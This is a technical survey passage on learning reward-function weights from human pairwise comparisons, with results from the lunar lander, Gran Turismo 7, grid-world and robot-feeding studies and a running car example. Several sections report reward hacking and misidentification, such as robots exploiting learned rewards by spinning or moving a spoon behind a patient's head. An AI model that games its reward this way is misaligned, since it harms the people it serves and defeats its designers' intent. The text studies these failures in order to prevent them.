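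The engine weights are a plausible cause. They apply at every step that an engine runs, while the crash and landing weights apply once. At 0.1 a step, running the main engine for 200 steps reduces the total reward by 20, which equals the difference in reward between a safe landing and a crash. An agent trained on the first reward may therefore earn more reward by falling quickly than by flying carefully. The tilt weights also differ, so we could only determine which change mattered with another training run.

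Some rewards rank finished attempts well but are hard to learn from. One practitioner who saw TAC scores assigned 1,000 to a safe landing and zero to everything else. This reward function agreed well with the expert, with a TAC of 0.73, but agents trained with it succeeded only 17% of the time. An agent that has never landed safely gets zero for every attempt, so it can't tell which ones came close.

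Comparing whole trajectories provides little evidence about how much step-by-step help an agent needs. Suppose a lander starts 100 metres from the pad and stops 10 metres away. Ignoring discounting, its total change in distance is −90 whatever route it took, because the intermediate changes cancel out. Changes in speed, tilt and leg contact cancel in the same way. The expert's answers can therefore show how much worse it is to finish far from the pad, but not how strongly to reward each step towards it.

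The default reward's weights for distance and safe landing are equal in size. With Soft-TAC, the learned landing weight was 2 to 16 times the distance weight. This difference might explain why the default reward was easier to learn from, although Muslimani and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The range from 2 to 16 also shows how loosely 148 answers determined the weights. All ten fits used the same answers and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting policies varied at least as much. For the cross-entropy weights, the mean success rate was 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1667, the largest possible for ten success rates with that mean. It can occur only if five of the policies landed on the pad every time and the other five never did.

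A designer who fits the weights once and trains one agent could therefore get either result from the same answers. The designer could detect the problem by fitting the weights several times and testing a policy from each fit, but this would require more training runs.

### Learning weights for sub-rewards that nobody wrote by hand

In the CARLA and lunar lander studies, people wrote the sub-rewards. Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, had a language model write them instead, then fitted the sub-rewards' weights to human preferences. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

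The method first trains a policy with equal weights, then adapts that policy when the preferences produce new weights, instead of starting again. Each update combines the usual training step with a step along the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one sub-reward without doing worse on another. In the running example, driving and circling are both on the front, but staying parked is not, because circling earns more speed credit with no loss of progress and no extra collisions.

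Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot tasks, with five training runs for each. The robot learned to unlock a door and open a window much faster than with Text2Reward, a system in which a language model writes the reward. Its final success rate on these two tasks was close to that achieved with a reward designed by experts. On a third task, opening a cabinet door, its final success rate was higher than with the expert-designed reward.

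Liu and colleagues' policy differed from the expert baseline in its sub-rewards, their weights and the training method. They report no run that kept the equal weights, so their results don't show how much the preferences helped. They also present success rates only as learning curves. Adapting an existing policy is still attractive, because a designer who revises the weights several times would otherwise need a full training run each time. It might work less well near a tipping point, where a small change in the weights causes a large change in the best policy.

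*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns some of the sub-rewards from demonstrations. It fits a neural network to each demonstrator's behaviour and uses its output as one sub-reward. It then learns the weights from comparisons while the agent trains. After each answer, the agent continues training on the average weights under the new posterior.

The networks' outputs can differ greatly in scale, which affects the choice model. If one sub-reward's totals are huge, a single answer can rule out most of the possible weights. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned sub-reward by the return that an agent imitating its demonstrator would earn.

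The first test used a small grid world with a fire extinguisher and six lost people. One sub-reward was hand-written and gave 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher. The other came from 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. A simulated user always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

After 25 queries, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. Ten queries were enough for it to save everyone consistently, but it spent less time on the fire than after 25. Peschl and colleagues also trained agents on a range of manually chosen weights. The policy learned from comparisons matched the best trade-offs from that search without requiring a separate agent to be trained for each candidate weighting.

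They also trained a neural network reward from scratch using the method of Christiano and colleagues.

| Method | Queries | People saved | Steps at extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (Peschl and colleagues) | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Neural network reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The network had 40 times as many answers, but it had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written sub-reward. The comparison therefore shows how far good sub-rewards can reduce the number of answers needed, but not that a weighted sum would outperform the network if both had the same information.

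### What the new weights could not change

Peschl and colleagues' second test used a larger grid with packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. The agent had a hand-written sub-reward for deliveries and two sub-rewards learned from demonstrations, one by a demonstrator who helped people and one by a demonstrator who cleaned tiles. Both demonstrators avoided the vases. The simulated user wanted the three jobs done in particular proportions, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned.

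With 25 queries for each set of proportions, most policies came close to the requested mix, but agents with a higher weight on deliveries broke more vases because the delivery sub-reward did not account for vases. A designer who asked for more deliveries would also have got more broken vases, even if their answers about the three jobs were perfectly consistent.

Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery sub-reward and had the simulated user prefer whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases. Both remaining sub-rewards discouraged breakages, and the algorithm allowed no negative weights, so no weighting could encourage breakages.

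Requiring non-negative weights protects against a malicious user only if every sub-reward encourages safe behaviour. It can also prevent an honest user from correcting a fault that all the demonstrators share. The CARLA study took the opposite risk by allowing a negative weight, which let users' answers to preference queries reverse the designer's view of one sub-reward. A designer who is sure that collisions are bad can fix the sign of the collision weight and still learn its size from the answers.

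### Active and random queries compared by the policies they produce

The delivery test also provides some of the most direct evidence that choosing queries actively can improve the trained policy. Peschl and colleagues gave the same sets of preferences to agents with queries chosen by volume removal and agents with random pairs as queries, then measured how far each policy's mix of jobs was from the requested mix.

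When queries were chosen actively, the policies came closer to the requested mix as the number of queries grew. Random queries helped much less, and policies trained with 50 of them matched the request less well than those trained with 25. Peschl and colleagues suspect this happened because all the pairs came from the agent's current behaviour. Two trajectories from the same policy often show a similar balance of jobs, so a random pair is unlikely to present a real trade-off. Active selection could search many pairs for one that did.

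Volume removal's preference for identical trajectories apparently did little harm here, probably because exact matches were rare in grids with random layouts.

Actively choosing queries also kept its advantage when some answers were random. When the simulated user answered 10% of queries at random, the policies matched the requested mix much less well, but further noise had a smaller additional effect. Even with 30% random answers, active choice gave slightly better results than random choice with no noise. The experiment didn't test the more systematic mistakes that real people make, such as consistently overlooking one of the jobs.

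### Learning the sub-rewards when the weights are given

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) reverses the problem by having the user state the weights and the algorithm learn the sub-rewards from comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls learning unknown weights over known objectives the "dual" of learning the objectives themselves.

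In Mu and colleagues' method, each query includes two clips and a set of weights. For a car, the question might be which clip is better if speed counts for 70% and safety for 30%. A neural network learns several sub-rewards that predict the answers when combined with the stated weights. The agent then learns one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the weights without retraining the policy.

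This is a different way to reduce the time it takes to set weights by hand. A designer could raise the safety weight in bad weather and see how the car's driving changed. The designer would still need trial and error, but each trial would take seconds instead of a training run.

Mu and colleagues compared an agent trained on sub-rewards learned with their method to one trained on the true sub-rewards. In an energy storage task and a three-lane highway task, the agent with learned sub-rewards scored higher on average across randomly drawn weights. A program answered the queries using the true reward, so the answers could not have contained better information about the goal than the true reward did. The agent probably scored higher because the learned reward was easier to train on. In the highway task, the agent with the true reward improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly,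 while the agent with the learned reward improved steadily.

People would struggle to provide this kind of feedback. In each round, the method collected 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs of clips under each of ten sets of weights. People would also have to imagine caring exactly 70% about speed, which is the kind of judgment that comparisons were meant to replace.

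## What the policy remains sensitive to

The argument that preference learning reduces sensitivity to reward weights is that people judge behaviour more easily than they choose numbers. A designer has little basis for choosing between progress weights of 0.71 and 0.73, but can easily say whether the car should drive or circle. The best policy switches between these two behaviours at a particular ratio of weights, and one correct answer puts the learned weights on the right side of it. Likewise, wherever a small change in the weights replaces one best policy with another, comparing the two policies' trajectories tests which side of the switch the weights should be on.

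Averaging the sampled weight vectors adds some protection. The weight vectors that satisfy a set of error-free answers form a convex region, so the average of samples from it also satisfies every answer and usually lies some way inside the edge. A designer who tunes by hand and stops as soon as the car drives well could settle on weights where a small change would sharply alter its behavior.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the designer's hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn an additive correction. One test started from the true reward for a pandemic lockdown policy, but with the penalty for critical cases cut to a twentieth. Another removed the sub-reward for speed from a traffic control task. PBRR repaired both rewards using simulated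 answers, and the traffic reward needed only one round of queries. The twentyfold error in a hand-set weight therefore did not determine the final policy. But the starting reward still mattered, because PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in a small grid world when that reward was a random neural network.

### What comparisons leave unchanged

Learning the reward weights from comparisons does not change which policy is best for a given set of weights. A progress weight of 0.71 makes the car circle whether it is learned or set by hand. Comparisons can make it more likely that the weights end up in the right region, but an error that crosses a tipping point does as much damage as it would with hand-set weights.

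Answers are also least reliable near a tipping point. If the designer's true progress weight is 0.75, driving beats circling by only 0.3 in return, and with β at 1 the designer picks "drive" 57% of the time. Even after 25 answers to the same query, the majority would favour circling nearly a quarter of the time. That mistake lowers the return by only 0.3 under the designer's own weights. But the small loss is reassuring only if the sub-rewards cover everything the designer cares about, because a missing sub-reward can make two trajectories look nearly tied when the designer strongly prefers one.

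Preference learning also introduces design choices that can each change the policy, including the loss function, the choice model and the pairs to compare.

### The loss function in Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues tested the loss function in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They first tried to learn a reward for fast driving from 56 laps by the game's built-in drivers in 19 different cars. They drew random groups of five laps, ranked each group by lap time rather than by human judgment, and turned the rankings into 1,429 pairs. The algorithm learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the other weights stayed fixed.

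For each loss, they learned the weight six times and trained a new agent with each resulting weight. The agents had to drive all 552 cars in the game around a 13.6 km circuit. The table compares the averages with the results of an agent trained on the game's default reward.

| Reward | Progress weight | Lap time (seconds) | Lap time ÷ built-in driver's | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 0.996 | 11.0 |
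| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 0.971 | 1.2 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 0.991 | 5.0 |

From the same comparisons, Soft-TAC and cross-entropy learned weights that differed by a factor of 14. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight were significantly faster than those trained with the cross-entropy weight or the unchanged weight, and they left significantly fewer laps unfinished. The cross-entropy agents were slower than those trained with the unchanged weight.

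Agreement with the labels would not have predicted this difference. The TAC was 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, so both rewards ranked about 98% of pairs correctly. Muslimani and colleagues trace the difference to the few misranked pairs. Under cross-entropy, these pairs pulled the weight down enough to offset the upward pull of the correctly ranked pairs, so the weight stopped rising at about 0.5. Under Soft-TAC, they had almost no effect. The labels came from lap times, so human error did not cause the misrankings. The reward function apparently could not fit these pairs with its other weights fixed, and nearly ignoring their correct labels happened to produce a faster car.

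Increasing the weight fourteenfold reduced the lap time by only 2.5%, although it had a much larger effect on incomplete laps. Learning the weight did not make lap times more repeatable. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1.8 seconds for Soft-TAC, compared with 0.5 seconds for the default reward. One of Soft-TAC's six learned weights was 3.9 and the others were between 7.2 and 8.2, which may explain part of the difference.

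### Aggressive and timid driving

The second test did use human judgment. Experts watched videos of 79 races in which a car started last and chased 19 opponents. They ranked the races in groups, from most aggressive to most timid, and the rankings gave 118 pairs of races. The algorithm learned two weights, one for the overtaking reward and one for the collision penalty. In the table, a final place of 0 is first and 19 is last.

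| Style and reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
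| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Timid, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |

Soft-TAC produced more extreme driving than cross-entropy in both the aggressive and timid styles. Its aggressive cars left the track significantly more often but did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish higher. Its timid cars differed significantly from the default on all four measures, but not from the timid cars trained with cross-entropy. The effect of the choice of loss was therefore less clear here than in the fast driving test.

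The two default rows have identical weights, but the cars in one collided twice as often as the cars in the other. This is probably because Muslimani and colleagues evaluated aggressive saved versions of the policies in one test and timid versions in the other, using the same selection rule for every reward. Choosing when to stop training can therefore change the driving style as much as a large change in the weights.

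The timid rewards also had negative TAC scores with both losses, between −0.24 and −0.32. Their rankings contradicted the experts' on more pairs than they matched, and the cars trained on these rewards still drove timidly.

### Different people and different random seeds

Muslimani and colleagues also learned rewards for a simulated arm that has to reach a target, using ratings from seven people. They converted the ratings into about 9,900 pairs per person and fitted separate neural network rewards to each person's pairs. Average returns under the true reward ranged across people from −13 to −48 with the Soft-TAC loss and from −14 to −53 with cross-entropy. An agent trained on the true reward scored −3.5. The gap between the best and worst person was at least 35 points with either loss, while changing the loss moved the overall average by 7. The people whose rewards worked badly also had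 thousands of pairs each, so they were not short of data.

In the lunar lander study, learning the reward weights did not clearly make success more predictable than setting them by hand, even though all the learned rewards came from the same answers. The standard deviation of the success rate, calculated from the reported standard errors, was 0.53 for weights learned with cross-entropy and 0.39 for those learned with Soft-TAC. It was 0.44 among practitioners who tuned the weights without TAC scores and 0.45 among those who saw them. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the learned weights, because each practitioner's success rate is an average over five trained agents, which reduces the spread, while each learned reward's rate comes from only one.

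### Errors in the choice model

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much error a slightly wrong model of the person can cause in the inferred reward. It studies demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the problem is much the same.

Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their result holds for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small. There is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that limit in every state, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error in the reward parameters exceeds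 half its largest possible value. To construct such a person, they change the probabilities of the actions that appear in the data and almost nothing else. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the KL divergence between the real and predicted action probabilities. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the data falls as the parameters move away from their best values. The result requires this probability to be strongly log-concave in the parameters. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but they found that many natural biases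 satisfy it.

The same argument should apply to Bradley–Terry answers about a weighted sum, but the constant c is zero if the queries leave any direction in the space of weights untested. For example, if no trajectory in the car's pool includes a collision, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing about wc.

In experiments, small errors in modelling a person did little harm. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip in a grid world, people who cared too little about later rewards, and people who misjudged a lunar lander's engines. The error in the inferred reward shrank in each case as the model of the person improved. Hong and colleagues then collected lunar lander demonstrations from ten people. These participants misjudged gravity, so they often crashed before moving the lander far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the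 assumed model was shifted gradually from near-perfect play towards the way the participants played.

Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, so none tested whether a modelling error can upset the balance between several weights. They also measured errors in the reward, not in the trained policy. Hong and colleagues explain that no general bound on performance is possible, because in some environments, such as that of a car near a tipping point, a small disagreement about reward can lead to a large difference in behaviour.

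Large modelling errors are more serious. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared reward inference that correctly modelled a person's irrationality with inference that assumed the person was rational apart from random mistakes. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the algorithm wrongly concludes that they value the two about equally.

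Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise in simulated answers to comparisons in a grid world. Raising the noise by 10% made no difference to PBRR, but doubling it lowered performance. With the noise doubled, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly 75% of the time.

### Near-certain answers

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, it can be sensitive to small errors in strong preferences. Suppose people choose option A over C 99% of the time and C over B only 2% of the time. Two training runs might learn the A-over-C probability as 98.01% and 99.99%, each off by about 1%. The first run then predicts that people will pick A over B 50% of the time. The second predicts 99.5% by the paper's formula, though the paper reports 96%.

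Suppose a query shows two trips that are identical except that one includes a collision. With β at 1, a person whose collision weight is 4 picks the safe trip 98.2% of the time, and a person whose weight is 9 picks it 99.99% of the time. In 100 answers, the first person would make about two mistakes and the second would probably make none, so the two are hard to tell apart. But if a shortcut is worth 6 points and causes one collision, a car trained with a weight of 4 takes it and a car trained with a weight of 9 does not. To learn the size of the penalty, the algorithm needs queries in which avoiding a collision means giving up something else the person wants.

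### Which pairs people compared

The choice of queries can affect the final weights as well as the speed of learning. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the average gap between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some reward function matches all the probabilities exactly, the weighting makes no difference once there is enough data. Otherwise, the pairs queried most often have the most influence on the result.

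Suppose the algorithm knows that the car's progress weight is 0.5 and its collision weight is 1, and must learn only the speed weight. The designer picks "drive" over "circle" 60% of the time, which implies a speed weight of 0.63. The designer also picks "circle" over "stay parked" 60% of the time, which implies 0.05. No single weight fits both, so the learned weight depends on how often the algorithm asks each query. It learns about 0.22 if it asks them equally often, close to 0.63 if it asks mostly the first, and close to 0.05 if it asks mostly the second. All these values still make the car drive to the goal, but 0.63 is close to the tipping point of 0.69.

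A misspecified choice model is a particular problem for active learning, because the algorithm uses that model to pick unusual pairs. If the model is wrong, more active queries could make the algorithm more confident in weights that fit only those pairs. Random queries at least give weights that are a compromise across the whole pool.

### Training new agents on a learned reward

A designer may want to reuse a learned reward later, with a better algorithm or a larger network. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch. Most studies report only how well the original agent did, which trained while the reward was still changing.

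The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A neural network learned the reward from 2,000 simulated answers about randomly chosen pairs of short clips. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, without changing the number of answers. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

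McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better-trained agent produced mostly good clips, so few of the answers concerned bad behaviour or the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, and the reward was least accurate for such behaviour. In a small grid world, by contrast, longer training did not clearly harm new agents.

In a second grid world, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had assigned mistakenly high rewards to parts of the other room that the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five networks removed the failures, because their errors in unfamiliar places partly cancelled. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so a designer who watched only them would not have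 noticed the problem.

A weighted sum should be less prone to this kind of failure, since it can't give a high reward in one corner of a room unless a sub-reward is high there. HalfCheetah's true reward is a weighted sum of forward speed and a penalty on effort, so a designer who had listed those two sub-rewards would have needed to learn only the ratio of their weights. That ratio could still be wrong, and a new algorithm could respond to it differently, as Booth and colleagues found with hand-set rewards.

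Later results on reusing learned rewards are better but still mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) trained reward networks that also encoded how the environment responds to actions. New agents trained on these frozen rewards roughly matched or outperformed agents trained on the true reward or alongside the learned one. With ordinary reward networks, new agents did better or worse than the original agent depending on the number of preference answers.

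Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards that PBRR had repaired, and these agents reached near-optimal performance in traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further, but the glucose policy deteriorated with much longer training. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used during the repair. A reward that works only for a certain length of training still depends on the learning algorithm's settings, a problem it shares with hand-set weights.

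### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor the CARLA experiment perturbed learned and hand-set weights by the same amount and compared what happened to the trained policies. A good model for such a test is Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Hyperparameters are an algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. Adkins and colleagues put scores from different environments on a common scale, where 0 is the 5th percentile of observed results and 1 is the 95th, and then define

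sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each environment − average score with the best single settings for all environments

Suppose one group of settings scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, a second scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 in both. Choosing the best group for each environment gives an average score of 0.85, and using the best single group for both gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

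They applied this to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, testing 625 combinations of four settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each combination. Several popular modifications raised PPO's best score but also made it more sensitive to its settings, and none clearly improved both. They also counted how many settings a user has to tune for each environment to get 95% of the best score.

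A version for reward weights could work as follows:

1. Choose several tasks with a measure of success that does not depend on the weights, such as trips completed without a collision.
2. Give ten people the same description of the goal for each task. Each person sets the weights by hand, answers actively chosen queries and answers random queries, with equal time for each and in a varied order.
3. Have each person repeat both kinds of queries with a fresh set of pairs.
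4. Put the sub-rewards on comparable scales, then turn every weight vector by the same small angles in random directions.
5. Train several agents on each original vector and each altered one.
6. Compare the spread in success.

Comparing policies trained on altered copies of one weight vector would show whether learned weights lie further than hand-set ones from points where a small change in the weights substantially changes the policy. Comparing policies between people, and between one person's two sets of queries, would show whether repeating the procedure gives the same policy. Training several agents on each vector helps distinguish both kinds of variation from ordinary randomness in training. The randomly chosen queries are the control for the actively chosen ones.

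Adkins and colleagues' count of settings would also be useful here, because preference learning has settings too. Muslimani and colleagues searched 18 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each loss before learning the lander's eight weights. If a designer has to retune β, the prior and the learning rate for every task, comparisons replace only some of the tuning.

The design can be run with modest computing power. It needs 2,750 training runs per task, with ten altered copies of each vector and five agents per vector. Adkins and colleagues' 4.3 million runs took about 4.5 years of GPU time, or 33 seconds each, and at that speed 2,750 runs would take about a day on one GPU. A simulator like CARLA, where each agent trained for 50 million steps, would take far longer. Choosing the size of the alterations is harder. The two practitioners in the lander study who got opposite results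 had weight vectors less than 4 degrees apart, and a test that altered the weights only in larger steps could miss such a change.

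## Checking a learned reward against the designer's intent

A designer can check a learned reward in four main ways. The weakest is to compare the learned weights with known true weights. A stronger check is whether the reward predicts people's answers to comparisons that weren't used for learning. The designer can also train a policy and calculate its regret, which here means the return the policy gives up under the true reward. Finally, people can watch the policy and rate what it does.

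| Check | Needs a known true reward? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true weights | Yes | Small errors that change the policy |
| Agreement with held-out comparisons | No | Behaviour absent from the test pairs |
| Regret of the trained policy | Yes | Failures in other environments, and anything the "true" reward leaves out |
| People's ratings of the policy | No | Rare failures, and whatever a recording doesn't show |

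Real people have no known true reward, so researchers can compare weights or calculate regret only with simulated users or with participants they have told what to prefer.

### Similar weights, different behaviour

Suppose the car designer's true weights are 1, 1 and 1, so that driving to the goal returns 11.8 and circling returns 9. Two algorithms learn different weights:

| Learned weights (ws, wp, wc) | Cosine similarity to true weights | Trained car | Regret |
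|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8, 1) | 0.99 | Circles | 2.8 |
| (0.1, 1, 10) | 0.64 | Drives to the goal | 0 |

The first vector is close to the true one and the second is far from it, but only the second is on the right side of the tipping point. Cosine similarity also depends on the units of the features. If the designer measures progress in units a tenth of the size, the true weights become (1, 0.1, 1) and the first learned vector becomes (1.2, 0.08, 1). Their similarity rises from 0.987 to 0.996, although the car still circles.

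Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example from robot navigation. A user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates miss by the same amount in opposite directions:

| Estimated weights (length, smoothness) | Cosine similarity | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
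| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Cosine similarity can't distinguish the two estimates. Regret can, but which estimate has the lower regret depends on the destination. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret can be arbitrarily large for any similarity below 1, however close, and that near-zero regret in one environment doesn't guarantee any limit on it in another.

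They then tested how common these problems are in three planning tasks with three, four and eight sub-rewards. They drew 100 random weight vectors, treated one as the user's and the rest as estimates, and repeated this for 1,000 combinations of user and environment. The correlation between cosine similarity and the reward collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45, with individual cases ranging from −0.39 to 0.96. Reward in one environment was a good predictor of reward in another for a drink-serving robot arm (average correlation 0.80), but a poor one for the driving and navigation tasks (0.44 and 0.48). Since the estimates were random rather than learned, these results don't show how often a learning algorithm makes such errors.

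They weaken some of the evidence for active queries. Many studies of weighted sums report that one selection rule raises cosine similarity faster than another, but a faster rise may not mean a better policy, as the route-planning results for maximum regret showed.

### A distance that limits regret

A better measure compares how two reward functions rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, calculate one in three steps:

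1. Rewrite each reward function to remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. One method takes a fixed policy, for example one that acts at random, and finds V(s), the average return it earns from each state s. The new reward for a step is the average of R − V(s) + γV(next state).
2. Divide each rewritten reward function by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
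3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It also limits regret. If the learned reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A, then

true return of A − true return of B ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for that environment. The policy can still jump at a tipping point, but if the distance is small, the jump costs little under the true reward.

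Skalse and colleagues tested this on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Their distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, the earlier distance that Ellis and colleagues used in their selection rule. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced EPIC, also proved a limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues show that this limit fails when regret is measured relative to the range of possible returns.

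Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate for a completely opposite reward was 1.71, so the ordering was still useful. A designer working with a real person can't use the method, because it needs the true reward.

### Rewards that pass the test and train bad policies

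Checking a reward on held-out comparisons requires only a person's answers. The designer can report the share of answers the reward predicts, the probability it assigns to them, or a score such as TAC. All of these measures depend on which pairs are in the test set. The first learned reward for the car, with weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1, misorders only "drive" and "circle". If 95 of 100 test pairs include a parked car, this reward will predict at least 95% of the answers, but a car trained on it will never arrive.

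*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same failure with far more data. The researchers trained neural network rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. A program answered every query using the true reward. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 comparisons of new trajectories, then used that reward to train policies.

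| Task | Test answers predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the patient's face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but past the mouth the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching data, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good trajectories, and the arm trained on that data folded up and spun.

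A bad policy can also result from failed training. To distinguish this from a bad reward, Tien and colleagues calculated the return, under the learned reward, of each policy trained on it and of a policy trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the bad policy had the higher learned return (277 to 124 for feeding), so the reward was at fault. On a simulated cheetah, where the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, they used the reward learned from the largest dataset. The policy trained on the true reward had a learned return of 816 and the other policy had 191, so the learned reward was sound and training had failed.

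Several changes made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. When the simulated user got about 3% of the labels wrong, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect answers, but the policies performed much worse. Some rewards that predicted 99.5% of validation answers led to worse policies than others that predicted 98.5%.

Even a distance such as EPIC can mislead if the designer measures it on the wrong behaviour. On the feeding trajectories used for learning, the reward trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect answers (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the behaviour that the trained policies produced, the reward trained on noisy answers was further from the true reward (0.164 compared with 0.130).

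Collecting comparisons of the new policy's behaviour does not always fix the problem. Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, adding ten trajectories from the latest policy each time, and performance remained poor. They compared all possible pairs involving the new trajectories, so they tested the effect of fresh data but not of actively choosing queries.

Choosing better inputs helped more. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching, and adding a single yes-or-no input for "scratched" greatly improved scratching. A short list of well-chosen sub-rewards should therefore help, but the lunar lander study showed that it doesn't guarantee a good policy.

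### Low error without low regret

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this gap can persist however many answers people give. They assume a weighted sum and Bradley–Terry answers, the same model used for the car. Fitting the weights by cross-entropy then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

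where d is the number of sub-rewards, n is the number of answers and C is a constant. Collecting four times as many answers roughly halves the limit. But "error" here is the typical mistake in the predicted difference in return between the two options in a query, averaged over the queries people answered. If those queries never include a collision, an error in wc adds nothing to it.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the learned reward has an average regret of at least 0.1 for any number of answers n greater than one. The regret of a pessimistic policy, which, like the cautious robot in Lavaland, plans for the worst plausible weights, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

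Pessimism can reject the behavior the designer prefers. Suppose the designer's answers have fixed the car's speed and progress weights at 1 but leave the collision weight anywhere from 0 to 20. Driving then returns between 8 and 12, while circling always returns 9. A pessimistic car circles because driving could return only 8, even if the designer's true collision weight is 1. It would be better to ask the designer about collisions. Zhu and colleagues point out that an active algorithm could do this by choosing the pair whose difference in sub-rewards was least covered by earlier queries, though they don't test it.

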